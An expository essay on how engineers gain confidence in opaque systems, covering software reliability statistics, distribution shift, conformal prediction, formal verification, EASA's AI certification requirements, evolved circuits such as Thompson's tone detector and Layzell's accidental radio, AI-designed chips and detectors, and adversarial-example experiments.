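Engineers usually have reasons for confidence before a test. They reuse designs that have worked, change them a little at a time and keep them simple. They can also build a bridge to hold more than its expected load, because they know how load and strength are related. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such knowledge helps less with software, because programs tend to fail on unusual combinations of events rather than under an identifiable stress. It helps even less with the ECG network, whose builders did not design the method it uses.

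Redundancy might also achieve very low failure rates with only moderate testing of each program. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every answer, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs ($3p^2$, with $p = 10^{-6}$).

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer to handle. Voting still helps, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would imply, and the shortfall can be hard to detect. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail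 together once in ten million. Testers could run them for a century without seeing a joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they fail independently. Networks trained on the same death certificates are even less likely to fail independently than programs written by separate teams.

Engineers can also avoid needing such a low failure rate from any single component. They add a simple monitor, as independent as possible of the main system, that triggers a shutdown when a measurement leaves its safe range. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear plants told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers could feasibly support that figure by running about 30,000 demands without a failure. Other parts of the plant then have to provide the rest of the required safety.

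A monitor can catch only the errors it has a way to check for. One attached to the ECG network could detect a loose electrode or an impossible heart rate, but it could not detect a wrong risk score for a good recording unless it had another way to estimate the risk.

### When the next cases are different

The heart and Parkinson's networks make mistakes far more often than once in a billion cases, so a few thousand patients can be enough to estimate their error rates. The greater danger is that the tested cases aren't independent or that future cases will differ from them, in which case the arithmetic doesn't apply.

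Suppose that 1,000 scans come from ten hospitals, 100 from each. Scans from the same hospital share equipment, staff and a local population, so a system will tend to do well or badly on them together. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of scans by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of scans per hospital and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a hospital resemble one another, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Even if $\rho$ is only 0.05, the 1,000 scans are worth about 168 independent ones, and the limit after a clean record rises from 0.3% to 1.8%.

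Distribution shift can do more damage. The network in the pacemaker example was right for 95% of patients when one in ten had a pacemaker. It was right for 98% of patients without pacemakers and 68% of those with them, so in a clinic where half the patients have one, it would be right for 83%. Staff can predict this drop if they know the two rates.

A test record can't limit the failure rate for a kind of case that was missing from the test. If a fraction $q$ of future cases are of that kind, the system might fail on all of them, so after $n$ tests without a failure, the limit on the overall failure rate is roughly $q + 3/n$ instead of $3/n$. After 1,000 clean scans, a new scanner that produces 2% of future scans raises the limit from 0.3% to 2.3%. The same problem arises when a weather model is used to forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

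In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended the calculation for self-driving cars against critics, but made clear that it assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. A software update could therefore undermine a record that took years to build. Retraining a network can change every weight at once, so the old record may provide little evidence about the new version.

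People often notice when a photograph looks different from those in a test, but they may not notice that a new ECG machine smooths the trace slightly more than the old one, even if the smoothing removes the pattern the network uses.

### Guaranteed error rates without an explanation

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, uses a record of a model's past errors to provide a guarantee about its next answer. It works for any model, however opaque.

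Suppose a network estimates people's ages from their ECGs. Researchers test it on 99 patients who were not in its training data and work out how many years each estimate is off. They pick the 90th smallest error, which might be 12 years. For every new patient, they report the network's estimate plus or minus 12 years. This range will include the patient's true age at least 90% of the time.

The proof is short. If the new patient is drawn in the same way as the other 99, her error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are put in order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with $n$ patients and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, researchers use the error in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Then

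$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1-\alpha$$

where $X$ is the new trace, $Y$ is the true answer and $C(X)$ is the range the method gives. For a diagnosis, $C(X)$ is a set of possible labels, and it may contain both "ill" and "healthy", which gives the doctor nothing to act on. The guarantee holds even for a useless network, whose ranges will simply be very wide.

The proof requires the 100 patients to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. This condition is slightly weaker than independence, but a patient from a different hospital or a later decade can still violate it. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones. Their method requires researchers to know how the mix of inputs has changed, and assumes that the same trace still carries the same risk. In 2021, Isaac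 Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed widening the ranges whenever recent answers have been wrong too often. This suits forecasts that can be checked the next day, but a network that predicts death within a year could be wrong for months before anyone had the outcomes to correct it.

The 90% is also an average over patients. If one patient in ten had a pacemaker, the ranges could include the true age for 95% of patients without pacemakers and only 45% of those with them, and the overall figure would still be 90%. Researchers can calibrate each group separately if they know which groups matter and have enough cases in each. But Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual and still give useful ranges. Conformal prediction is therefore a sound way for a hospital to state how uncertain a network's answers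 are overall, but a doctor can't use it to decide whether to believe the answer for one unusual patient.

### Equal scores, different machines

A held-out test can also fail to distinguish between networks that will behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. These networks scored almost the same on held-out tests. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which use altered or unfamiliar cases. Networks trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Networks trained to classify everyday photographs also diverged when the researchers blurred or pixelated the images.

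Many sets of weights can fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and which one the builder gets depends on chance. Researchers call this problem underspecification. A high score is therefore evidence that a network has found a pattern that works on these data, but not that the pattern will work elsewhere.

Researchers have since disagreed about how common this is. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many models on pairs of image tests and found that those that did better on the familiar test usually did better on the unfamiliar one too. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues reply that many standard tests of this kind don't change the misleading patterns enough to penalise the models that depend on them. They see the close agreement between scores as partly a sign that the tests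 are too easy.

The results from 2020 and 2021 are compatible, because Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal scores. A hospital choosing between three networks, each with an AUC of 0.85, is also comparing models with nearly equal scores, and another test on the same kind of patients will not help it choose. It could test all three on traces from other machines and hospitals, and examine the cases where the networks disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong there.

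### Why a proof does not fill the gap

Mathematicians have a way to trust results that nobody understands. Lean is a programming language with a checker that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and from earlier steps. A proof may run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but anyone who trusts the checker only has to read the theorem's statement and make sure it means what they think it means.

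Formal verification applies the same idea to machines. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do and prove that it does so for every possible input, including those nobody has tested. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that no real problem was yet simple enough for such a proof to give practically complete assurance. Since then, engineers have proved that a working compiler, CompCert, and an operating-system kernel, seL4, meet their exact specifications.

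To prove that the ECG network correctly identifies people at risk of sudden death, someone would need a formula that picks out the dangerous traces from all possible lists of 60,000 voltages, and anyone who had such a formula would not need the network.

Engineers can prove narrower claims about networks when people understand what the inputs mean. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, examined small networks for an experimental system that warns pilots about possible collisions. The inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so the researchers could state requirements in those terms. For example, within certain ranges, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved that the networks met several requirements of this kind.

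For images and traces, researchers more often try to prove robustness, meaning that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. This requirement is sensible for a cat classifier, because a change too small to see does not turn a cat into a dog. It is much less sensible for a network that detects a signal people cannot perceive, because two ECGs that look identical may belong to patients with very different risks. The network is useful because it can tell these ECGs apart, and a proof that no invisible difference can alter its answer would show that it cannot.

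Even with a good specification, a proof applies to a formal model of a product and its surroundings, and the model may be wrong, as Littlewood and Strigini note. For example, no proof about the ECG network's code could show that a nurse had attached the electrodes correctly.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

For decades, aviation regulators have had to approve software without a proof or a long enough test. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry's guidance from around 1990, which set no numerical limits for software errors because no available method could support them. The guidance called for good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini considered well short of the assurance needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that extremely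 high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended this approach to machine learning. It began developing requirements after companies proposed certification projects that included neural networks. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a system trained on samples would perform adequately on new operational data. EASA responded with "learning assurance", which checks the data and the training process as well as the finished model.

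EASA's most recent technical text is Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, released on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not published its replies to the comments. A second proposal is to adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

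In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out what it expects from applicants. They must declare the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, called its operational domain, and show that it performs safely and reliably in them. They must explain how they selected and labelled the data and why the data represent those conditions. They also need evidence that the model generalises to new cases and is robust, including in abnormal conditions. Once the system is in use, someone has to monitor it for declining performance and for changes in the incoming data. EASA also asks for explanations at a level that suits the safety and operational context, and for a workable human role. It says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

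These requirements address the assumptions behind the rule of three more directly than the shortage of test hours. Declaring an operational domain limits the claim to cases like the tested ones, and monitoring gives people a chance to notice when the cases change. But applicants might specify the altitude, weather and sensor model and still leave out a setting that disturbs a signal nobody can perceive.

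EASA scales its demands to the risk and to how much people rely on the output. A software tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A tool that reads a signal people cannot perceive could be exempt only if another instrument could check its answers in time.

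## Evolved and AI-designed hardware taken apart in the laboratory

Engineers who cannot test a machine for long enough can sometimes learn more by taking it apart. Some of the most careful attempts have been on small circuits that a computer program produced by trial and error, keeping whatever worked. No person had designed these circuits, so engineers had to investigate how they worked almost as a biologist would.

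### A tone detector without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known of these circuits, which Thompson produced at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. It had to distinguish two tones, square waves whose voltage cycled between high and low either a thousand times a second (1 kHz) or ten thousand times a second (10 kHz). The output had to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other.

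An engineer would normally time the input by counting clock ticks while it is high, or by using a capacitor that takes a known time to charge. Thompson provided neither a clock nor a capacitor. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose components software can connect in different ways, and confined the circuit to a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell performs a simple logical operation, such as AND, on signals from its four neighbours in less than 5 nanoseconds. The 1 kHz tone stays high for 500,000 nanoseconds at a time, and many people thought 100 such fast cells could not measure such a long interval by themselves.

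A genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, chose the settings. A string of 1,800 bits specified everything about the corner, and the program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in a random order. An electronic circuit added up the output voltage over each burst, and the program calculated a score:

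$$\text{score} \propto \left|\, k_1 \sum_{\text{1 kHz}} V_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{\text{10 kHz}} V_t \,\right|$$

Here $V_t$ is the total for burst $t$, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are nearly equal constants. Thompson chose them so that a circuit copying its input to its output would score zero. When the constants were equal, small flaws in the measurement gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them.

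To make the next generation, the program kept the best string and produced 49 new ones from high-scoring parents. It usually joined part of one parent to part of another, then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. The procedure did not specify how a circuit should measure time.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying the input tone. By generation 2,550 its output waveforms would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer", but by about generation 4,100 the output was clean. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

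The waveforms looked absurd because the genetic algorithm was not bound by the rules of digital design. Designers keep each transistor either fully on or fully off, and they use a clock to control when a component's output may return to its own input. The algorithm's circuits could use voltages in between and feedback loops without a clock.

### Heat, a second chip and the grey cells

During the search, the chip stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C. Thompson later heated it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows. At its usual temperature, the output was steady for any tone above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz, so the 10 kHz and 1 kHz test tones were well within the steady ranges. Heating or cooling the chip shifted these limits, and the output flickered during the 10 kHz tone when the chip was hot and during the 1 kHz tone when it was cold. The circuit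 had no clock, so its only reference for time was the speed of its own components, which varies with temperature.

Thompson also loaded the circuit onto a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Later tests on a second chip of the same model also gave worse results. Chips of the same model have slightly different delays and capacitances, and the search had fitted the circuit to the first chip.

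An engineer would not have seen the distribution shift by reading the two chips' specifications. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that tolerated all of these conditions would score well. He thought this would probably work but was not certain, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

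To find out which cells mattered, he used ablation, removing or disabling part of an input or a system to see what depends on it. A program fixed the output of a randomly chosen cell at 0 or 1 and ran the test again. If the circuit still worked, the program left that cell fixed and tried another. This left 32 of the 100 cells unfixed.

Some of these 32 cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Holding the grey cells' outputs constant still made the circuit perform worse. The effect was severe for one cell, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that the grey cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

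### What the dissection found

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a detailed analysis in 1999 that explained much of the circuit, but popular accounts tend to end with the grey cells and the claim that nobody ever explained it.

When a circuit works properly, its output mostly reflects its task, so watching the output reveals little about the mechanism. Thompson and Layzell therefore had to disturb the circuit or measure signals inside it.

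They began by drawing the cells as ordinary logic gates. They knew this was only an approximation, but it let them divide the circuit into three parts, which they called A, B and C. It also showed that when the input is high, gates block every loop in parts A and B, just as an AND gate with a 0 on one input gives 0 whatever arrives at the other. Both parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds and stay there until the input drops. Part C, the loop that supplies the output, also does not change during this time.

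The output changes only just after the input drops. When Thompson and Layzell tried single pulses, the output reached the correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, whether the pulse had lasted 50 microseconds or 500. The circuit was therefore responding to the pulse's length, even though it had apparently been inactive during the pulse.

They found this hard to believe and tried several ways of detecting hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins, one at a time. This sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and none of these signals changed during the pulse. They also built a detector from two cells of the chip, in case pulses too short to see at the pins were circulating inside,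 but it detected none.

They then simulated the circuit on a computer with many different delays and stray capacitances, but the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones. A copy built from separate small chips did not work either. This suggested that the circuit depended on some property of the FPGA that both the simulation and the copy lacked.

Thompson and Layzell also used the record of the search to examine the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor's output always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

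Part A of the final circuit oscillates in a similar way when the input drops. The first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ after long and short pulses, and parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this step well enough to simulate it. It depends on exact delays in the signals from A to B and C, and all the grey cells lie on or beside the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore matter because they affect how long the signals take.

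Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the length of the pulse set the starting state of part A. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but could not confirm it. They had ruled out most of the alternatives, including circulating pulses and the chip heating itself.

### Answering one safety question

An engineer who wanted to use this circuit might worry less about the missing explanation than about whether the circuit would keep working. Even a simple system with feedback loops can behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly, with no outside cause. The genetic algorithm tested each candidate for only five seconds, so it could have selected a circuit that would fail after a week.

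The analysis of the loops gave good reason to dismiss this worry. The logic returns to the same fixed state each time the input goes high, at least a thousand times a second, so erratic behaviour cannot build up in the loops from one pulse to the next. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. They could conclude this without knowing how the circuit measured the pulse.

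The reset also makes a test record more informative. Without it, an hour of faultless running might be evidence only about the first hour. If every pulse starts afresh, an hour of the 1 kHz tone contains 3.6 million separate trials, and by the rule of three, a faultless hour would put the failure rate below about one pulse in 1.2 million, with 95% confidence.

This reasoning is incomplete. Whatever stores the length of the pulse is not part of the logic state, so the reset may not clear it completely. The reset also does not address heat, ageing or a change of chip, which a manufacturer would have to investigate separately. The tests on temperature and on the second chip had already given reason to worry. Still, the partial analysis answered a specific question that testing could have answered only slowly, if at all.

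Thompson and Layzell also suggested placing such a circuit inside a simpler system that could detect a failure and reset the circuit. This is easier if designers know how the circuit is likely to fail, even if they do not know how it works.

### The oscillator that became a radio

A few years later, Layzell used a genetic algorithm to look for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating voltage. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the target was 25 kHz and that the components were ten transistors, with no capacitors to set the timing. The transistors plugged into a board on which a computer could make or break connections using electronic switches. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, puts the number of switches at about 1,500.

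Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, and when Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search got nowhere. He therefore gave credit for any output, even noise, so that there would be something to improve. For circuits with a measured frequency above 60 Hz, the score was

$$\text{score} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The constant $k$ sets how much frequency counts relative to strength. A signal close to 25 kHz made the bracket large, and a steady one brought the fraction close to 1. Below 60 Hz, a circuit received only $a$, because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz and Layzell did not want to reward circuits for picking that up.

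Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, their outputs were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Layzell had excluded the mains as an unwanted source, but not these signals, which nobody in the room could sense. The circuits scored well because the 20 readings took only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time.

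The circuits used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial, connected to an open switch that let almost no current through. A radio needs this kind of input to pick up weak signals. Bird and Layzell confirmed that the circuits had one by bringing a hand close to them, which made the output voltage rise. The test makes it plausible that the signals came from computers, but does not show that they did. The circuits had satisfied the measurement without doing what Layzell wanted, much as a trained network can score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but is unrelated to what the network is meant to learn.

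Some other circuits evolved on the same board stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. Current had been flowing through the oscilloscope to ground, and when he simulated a circuit with a resistor in its place, the circuit worked. This fully explained the failures and suggested a remedy.

Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Layzell reloaded a design, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. The circuits probably depended on electric charge left behind as the switches closed, and a tiny disturbance in the power supply was enough to disrupt them.

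Even the successful oscillators were hard to explain. Their frequency changed by up to 30% when Layzell replaced the transistors with others of the same type. A simulation that included the expected stray capacitances did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly played a part, but he could measure only their inputs and outputs.

Bird and Layzell valued the radio as a sensor nobody had specified. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sensor in a similar way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask passed currents through a dish of iron solution, where metal threads grew and dissolved. By increasing the current when the threads responded as he wanted, he got them to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one in about half a day. Bird and Layzell argue that nobody could have discovered such a sensor in a simulation, because the programmer decides in advance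 which influences to include, and a simulated board without computers nearby would never have become a radio.

The same restriction can help an engineer. A search run entirely in a simulator cannot exploit a soldering iron or a peculiarity of one chip, because the simulator contains neither.

### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

Recent AI-designed hardware mostly comes from searches that use simulations. The chips in phones and car radars contain small metal structures that guide and combine radio signals. Designers usually adapt familiar shapes, such as spirals. In inverse design, they instead specify how the structure should respond, and a program searches for a shape that does so.

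Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025) describes work on AI-designed chips at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said of the designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Futurism reported that the researchers were not entirely sure how the chips worked. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

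*Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, shows how the method works in a related antenna project. The researchers divide a surface into 12 by 12 pixels, each metal or empty, which allows about $2 \times 10^{43}$ patterns. Simulating a pattern accurately means solving the equations of electromagnetism, which takes too long for a large search. They therefore trained a neural network to predict the results, using 300,000 quick simulations and 128,000 accurate ones. A genetic algorithm then used the network to assess about 4,000 patterns in less than a second and finished 100 generations in about two minutes.

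Nobody has to trust the opaque neural network in this method, because engineers can accurately simulate the pattern the search produces, or build it and measure it. This check matters because the network's errors can mislead the search. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which one additional pixel of metal substantially changes the response. A network that has learned to interpolate between its training examples may miss such a sudden change. The paper's own program uses AI to propose layouts, but it runs a physics simulator during the search and again at the end.

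The shapes are hard to explain even when no neural network is involved. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a method from the University of Southern California that does not use one. The program starts with a simple shape, adds or removes metal at random, simulates the result in full, and keeps the change only if the chip performs better. A commercial factory has made some of the chips using its standard process. Vinay Chenna, who developed the method, says, "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". His supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, can't explain them either.

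People know the physics that governs every part of the metal in these chips and can calculate how a finished shape will respond. But they have no short explanation of why one shape is better than another, and they may be unable to divide it into parts with separate jobs. The chips are opaque in Winsberg's sense because their makers cannot tell which features account for their success.

For many practical purposes, the calculation is enough. An engineer can test whether a chip will tolerate a slightly misplaced edge by moving the edge in the simulator. According to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, microwave devices designed by an inverse method perform well despite small variations in manufacturing. No simulation, however, could predict how Thompson's circuit would behave on the next chip, even though he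 and Layzell could say what most of its parts did.

"Humans cannot understand them" is therefore too strong if it suggests that people cannot predict how the wireless chips behave, but it fairly describes how little designers can learn from them. An engineer who knows why a spiral works can design a different one for a new purpose, whereas Chenna has to run the search again.

### Detectors that physicists explained afterwards

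Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a similar search and went further in explaining the results. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO detectors sense them by splitting a laser beam and sending each half down a separate arm 4 km long. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, which alters the light where the beams meet again.

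The researchers simulated a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that could imitate many different detectors, depending on its settings. Even a three-by-three grid had up to 187 adjustable settings. Their program improved thousands of starting designs and repeatedly removed parts that made no difference, using about 1.5 million hours of processor time. It found 50 designs that, in simulation, were more sensitive than Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, even after the researchers optimised Voyager's settings for the same signals. The best design for detecting waves from merging neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager, so it would detect them across a volume of space nearly 70 times as large.

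Krenn and colleagues explained three of the AI's designs in the paper that announced them. Spektrum's later article *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") nonetheless says that nobody understands why the AI's solution works.

The researchers first simplified each design using a method much like Thompson's. They set a mirror to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if the sensitivity hardly fell. After removing most of the parts, they could recognise what the remaining ones did.

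In the design for general use, each arm of the L has its own laser, and the light from the two arms meets at a beam splitter in the corner. The lasers are exactly out of phase. At the splitter's two outputs, the laser light has opposite signs but the gravitational-wave signals have the same sign. A mirror across one output sends its light back, so at the other output the laser light cancels while the signals add. This design needs two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

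The design for detecting exploding stars includes two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each, so the pressure of light can move them. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made all the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation, which kept light from moving them. The comparison showed that light pressure strengthened the signal about a thousandfold and added only a little noise. Physicists already knew of this effect, called an optical spring, but nobody had used it in this arrangement.

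The third design, a detector for merging neutron stars, was the least intuitive, and simplifying it halved its sensitivity. Rudin's objection to explaining an opaque model with a simpler one is weaker for a detector, because physicists could build the simplified version. Their explanation would then apply to the machine they were using, though they would have to decide whether the explanation was worth the lost sensitivity.

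Mario Krenn thinks that physicists will soon meet computer solutions they cannot understand. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he calls this the "dystopia of future science" but hopes that new tools, perhaps AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. The same report describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried to teach people what a network had learned. Chess grandmasters studied positions chosen to illustrate ideas used by AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, and became better at solving similar puzzles. Their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, though it is hard to tell how fully.

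### What a simulator can miss

A search run in a simulator can exploit gaps in the simulation or the score, though not a nearby soldering iron. Krenn and colleagues measured each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies across the range of interest. When they used fewer, the program produced detectors that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and poor in between. Like the radio, these designs scored well without doing the job, but the researchers could detect this by calculating the sensitivity at other frequencies.

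The researchers discovered another problem only after simplifying the designs. The search had accounted for noise from the lasers and from the quantum behaviour of light, but had mostly left out noise from the random motion of atoms in the mirrors' coatings. This thermal noise was unacceptably high in the designs with very short cavities between mirrors. The researchers reran the optimisation with a minimum distance of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres, which allowed wider beams and reduced the noise. They could correct the problem because they knew the physics that the simulation had left out. The designs still need detailed studies of how well operators could control them and how much stray loss of light they would tolerate.

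The builders of the ECG network cannot use this kind of check. To find out in advance whether a score is right, they would need a simulation of the patient's heart accurate enough to predict sudden death.

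## Experiments on signals in images that people cannot see

Researchers who cannot simulate a patient can still experiment on the data. They change images in a known way, or remove part of them, and test whether a network can still perform its task. Photographs and X-rays suit this approach because people can look at an altered image and confirm that they see nothing useful in it.

### Training on labels that look wrong

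In the 2010s, researchers found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Many regarded these altered photographs, known as adversarial examples, as glitches caused by quirks of the training data or by the huge number of pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the changes alter patterns that are real evidence of what a photograph shows.

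They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that $f$ averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

which means that it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if it stays useful after someone makes the most damaging small change $\delta$ to every image:

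$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model classify images, but changes too small to see can make it unreliable. Furriness is probably robust, since such changes can't make a furry dog look hairless. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, so it does not favour robust ones.

To find out whether useful but non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a strange training set:

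1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object.
2. They took a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and picked one of the ten labels at random, such as "cat".
3. They altered the pixels slightly until the network classified the photograph as a cat. People still saw a dog.
4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", and did the same for the rest of the collection.
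5. They trained a new network on the altered photographs alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The labels in the new training set would look random to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training scored 95.3%. On a set of larger photographs, the new network scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

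The researcher Gabriel Goh found that faint traces of visible features could account for a small part of this result. A second version of the experiment addressed this problem by changing the labels according to a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and would do badly on ordinary photographs. The new network still got 43.7% of them right, which is strong evidence that it had learned from patterns people could not see.

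The finding also helps explain why an altered photograph made to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled photographs. The types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if all the networks used similar hidden patterns.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained without labels than to those trained with them, whereas ordinary image features are useful to networks trained either way. *Adversarial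 Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the hidden patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than oddities of the dataset.

The result of the relabelling experiment still stands. A pattern can be real, in that it predicts the labels of new photographs, yet so fragile that an invisible change reverses it. A held-out test cannot detect this fragility. However, the changes in these experiments were deliberate, and a new camera is unlikely to alter an image in the most damaging way by chance.

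### Men's and women's retinas

Although people can classify everyday photographs without seeing the hidden patterns in them, they cannot tell a man's retina from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) described a Google network that could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.97. They trained it on about 1.8 million photographs to predict several things at once, including age and blood pressure. Their saliency maps mostly marked the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

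In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody had replicated the result and that Google had not shared the network. Eye specialists could only speculate about what the network used, and one half-serious suggestion was traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues therefore trained their own network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their network was right 82.9% of the time, and they published it for others to test.

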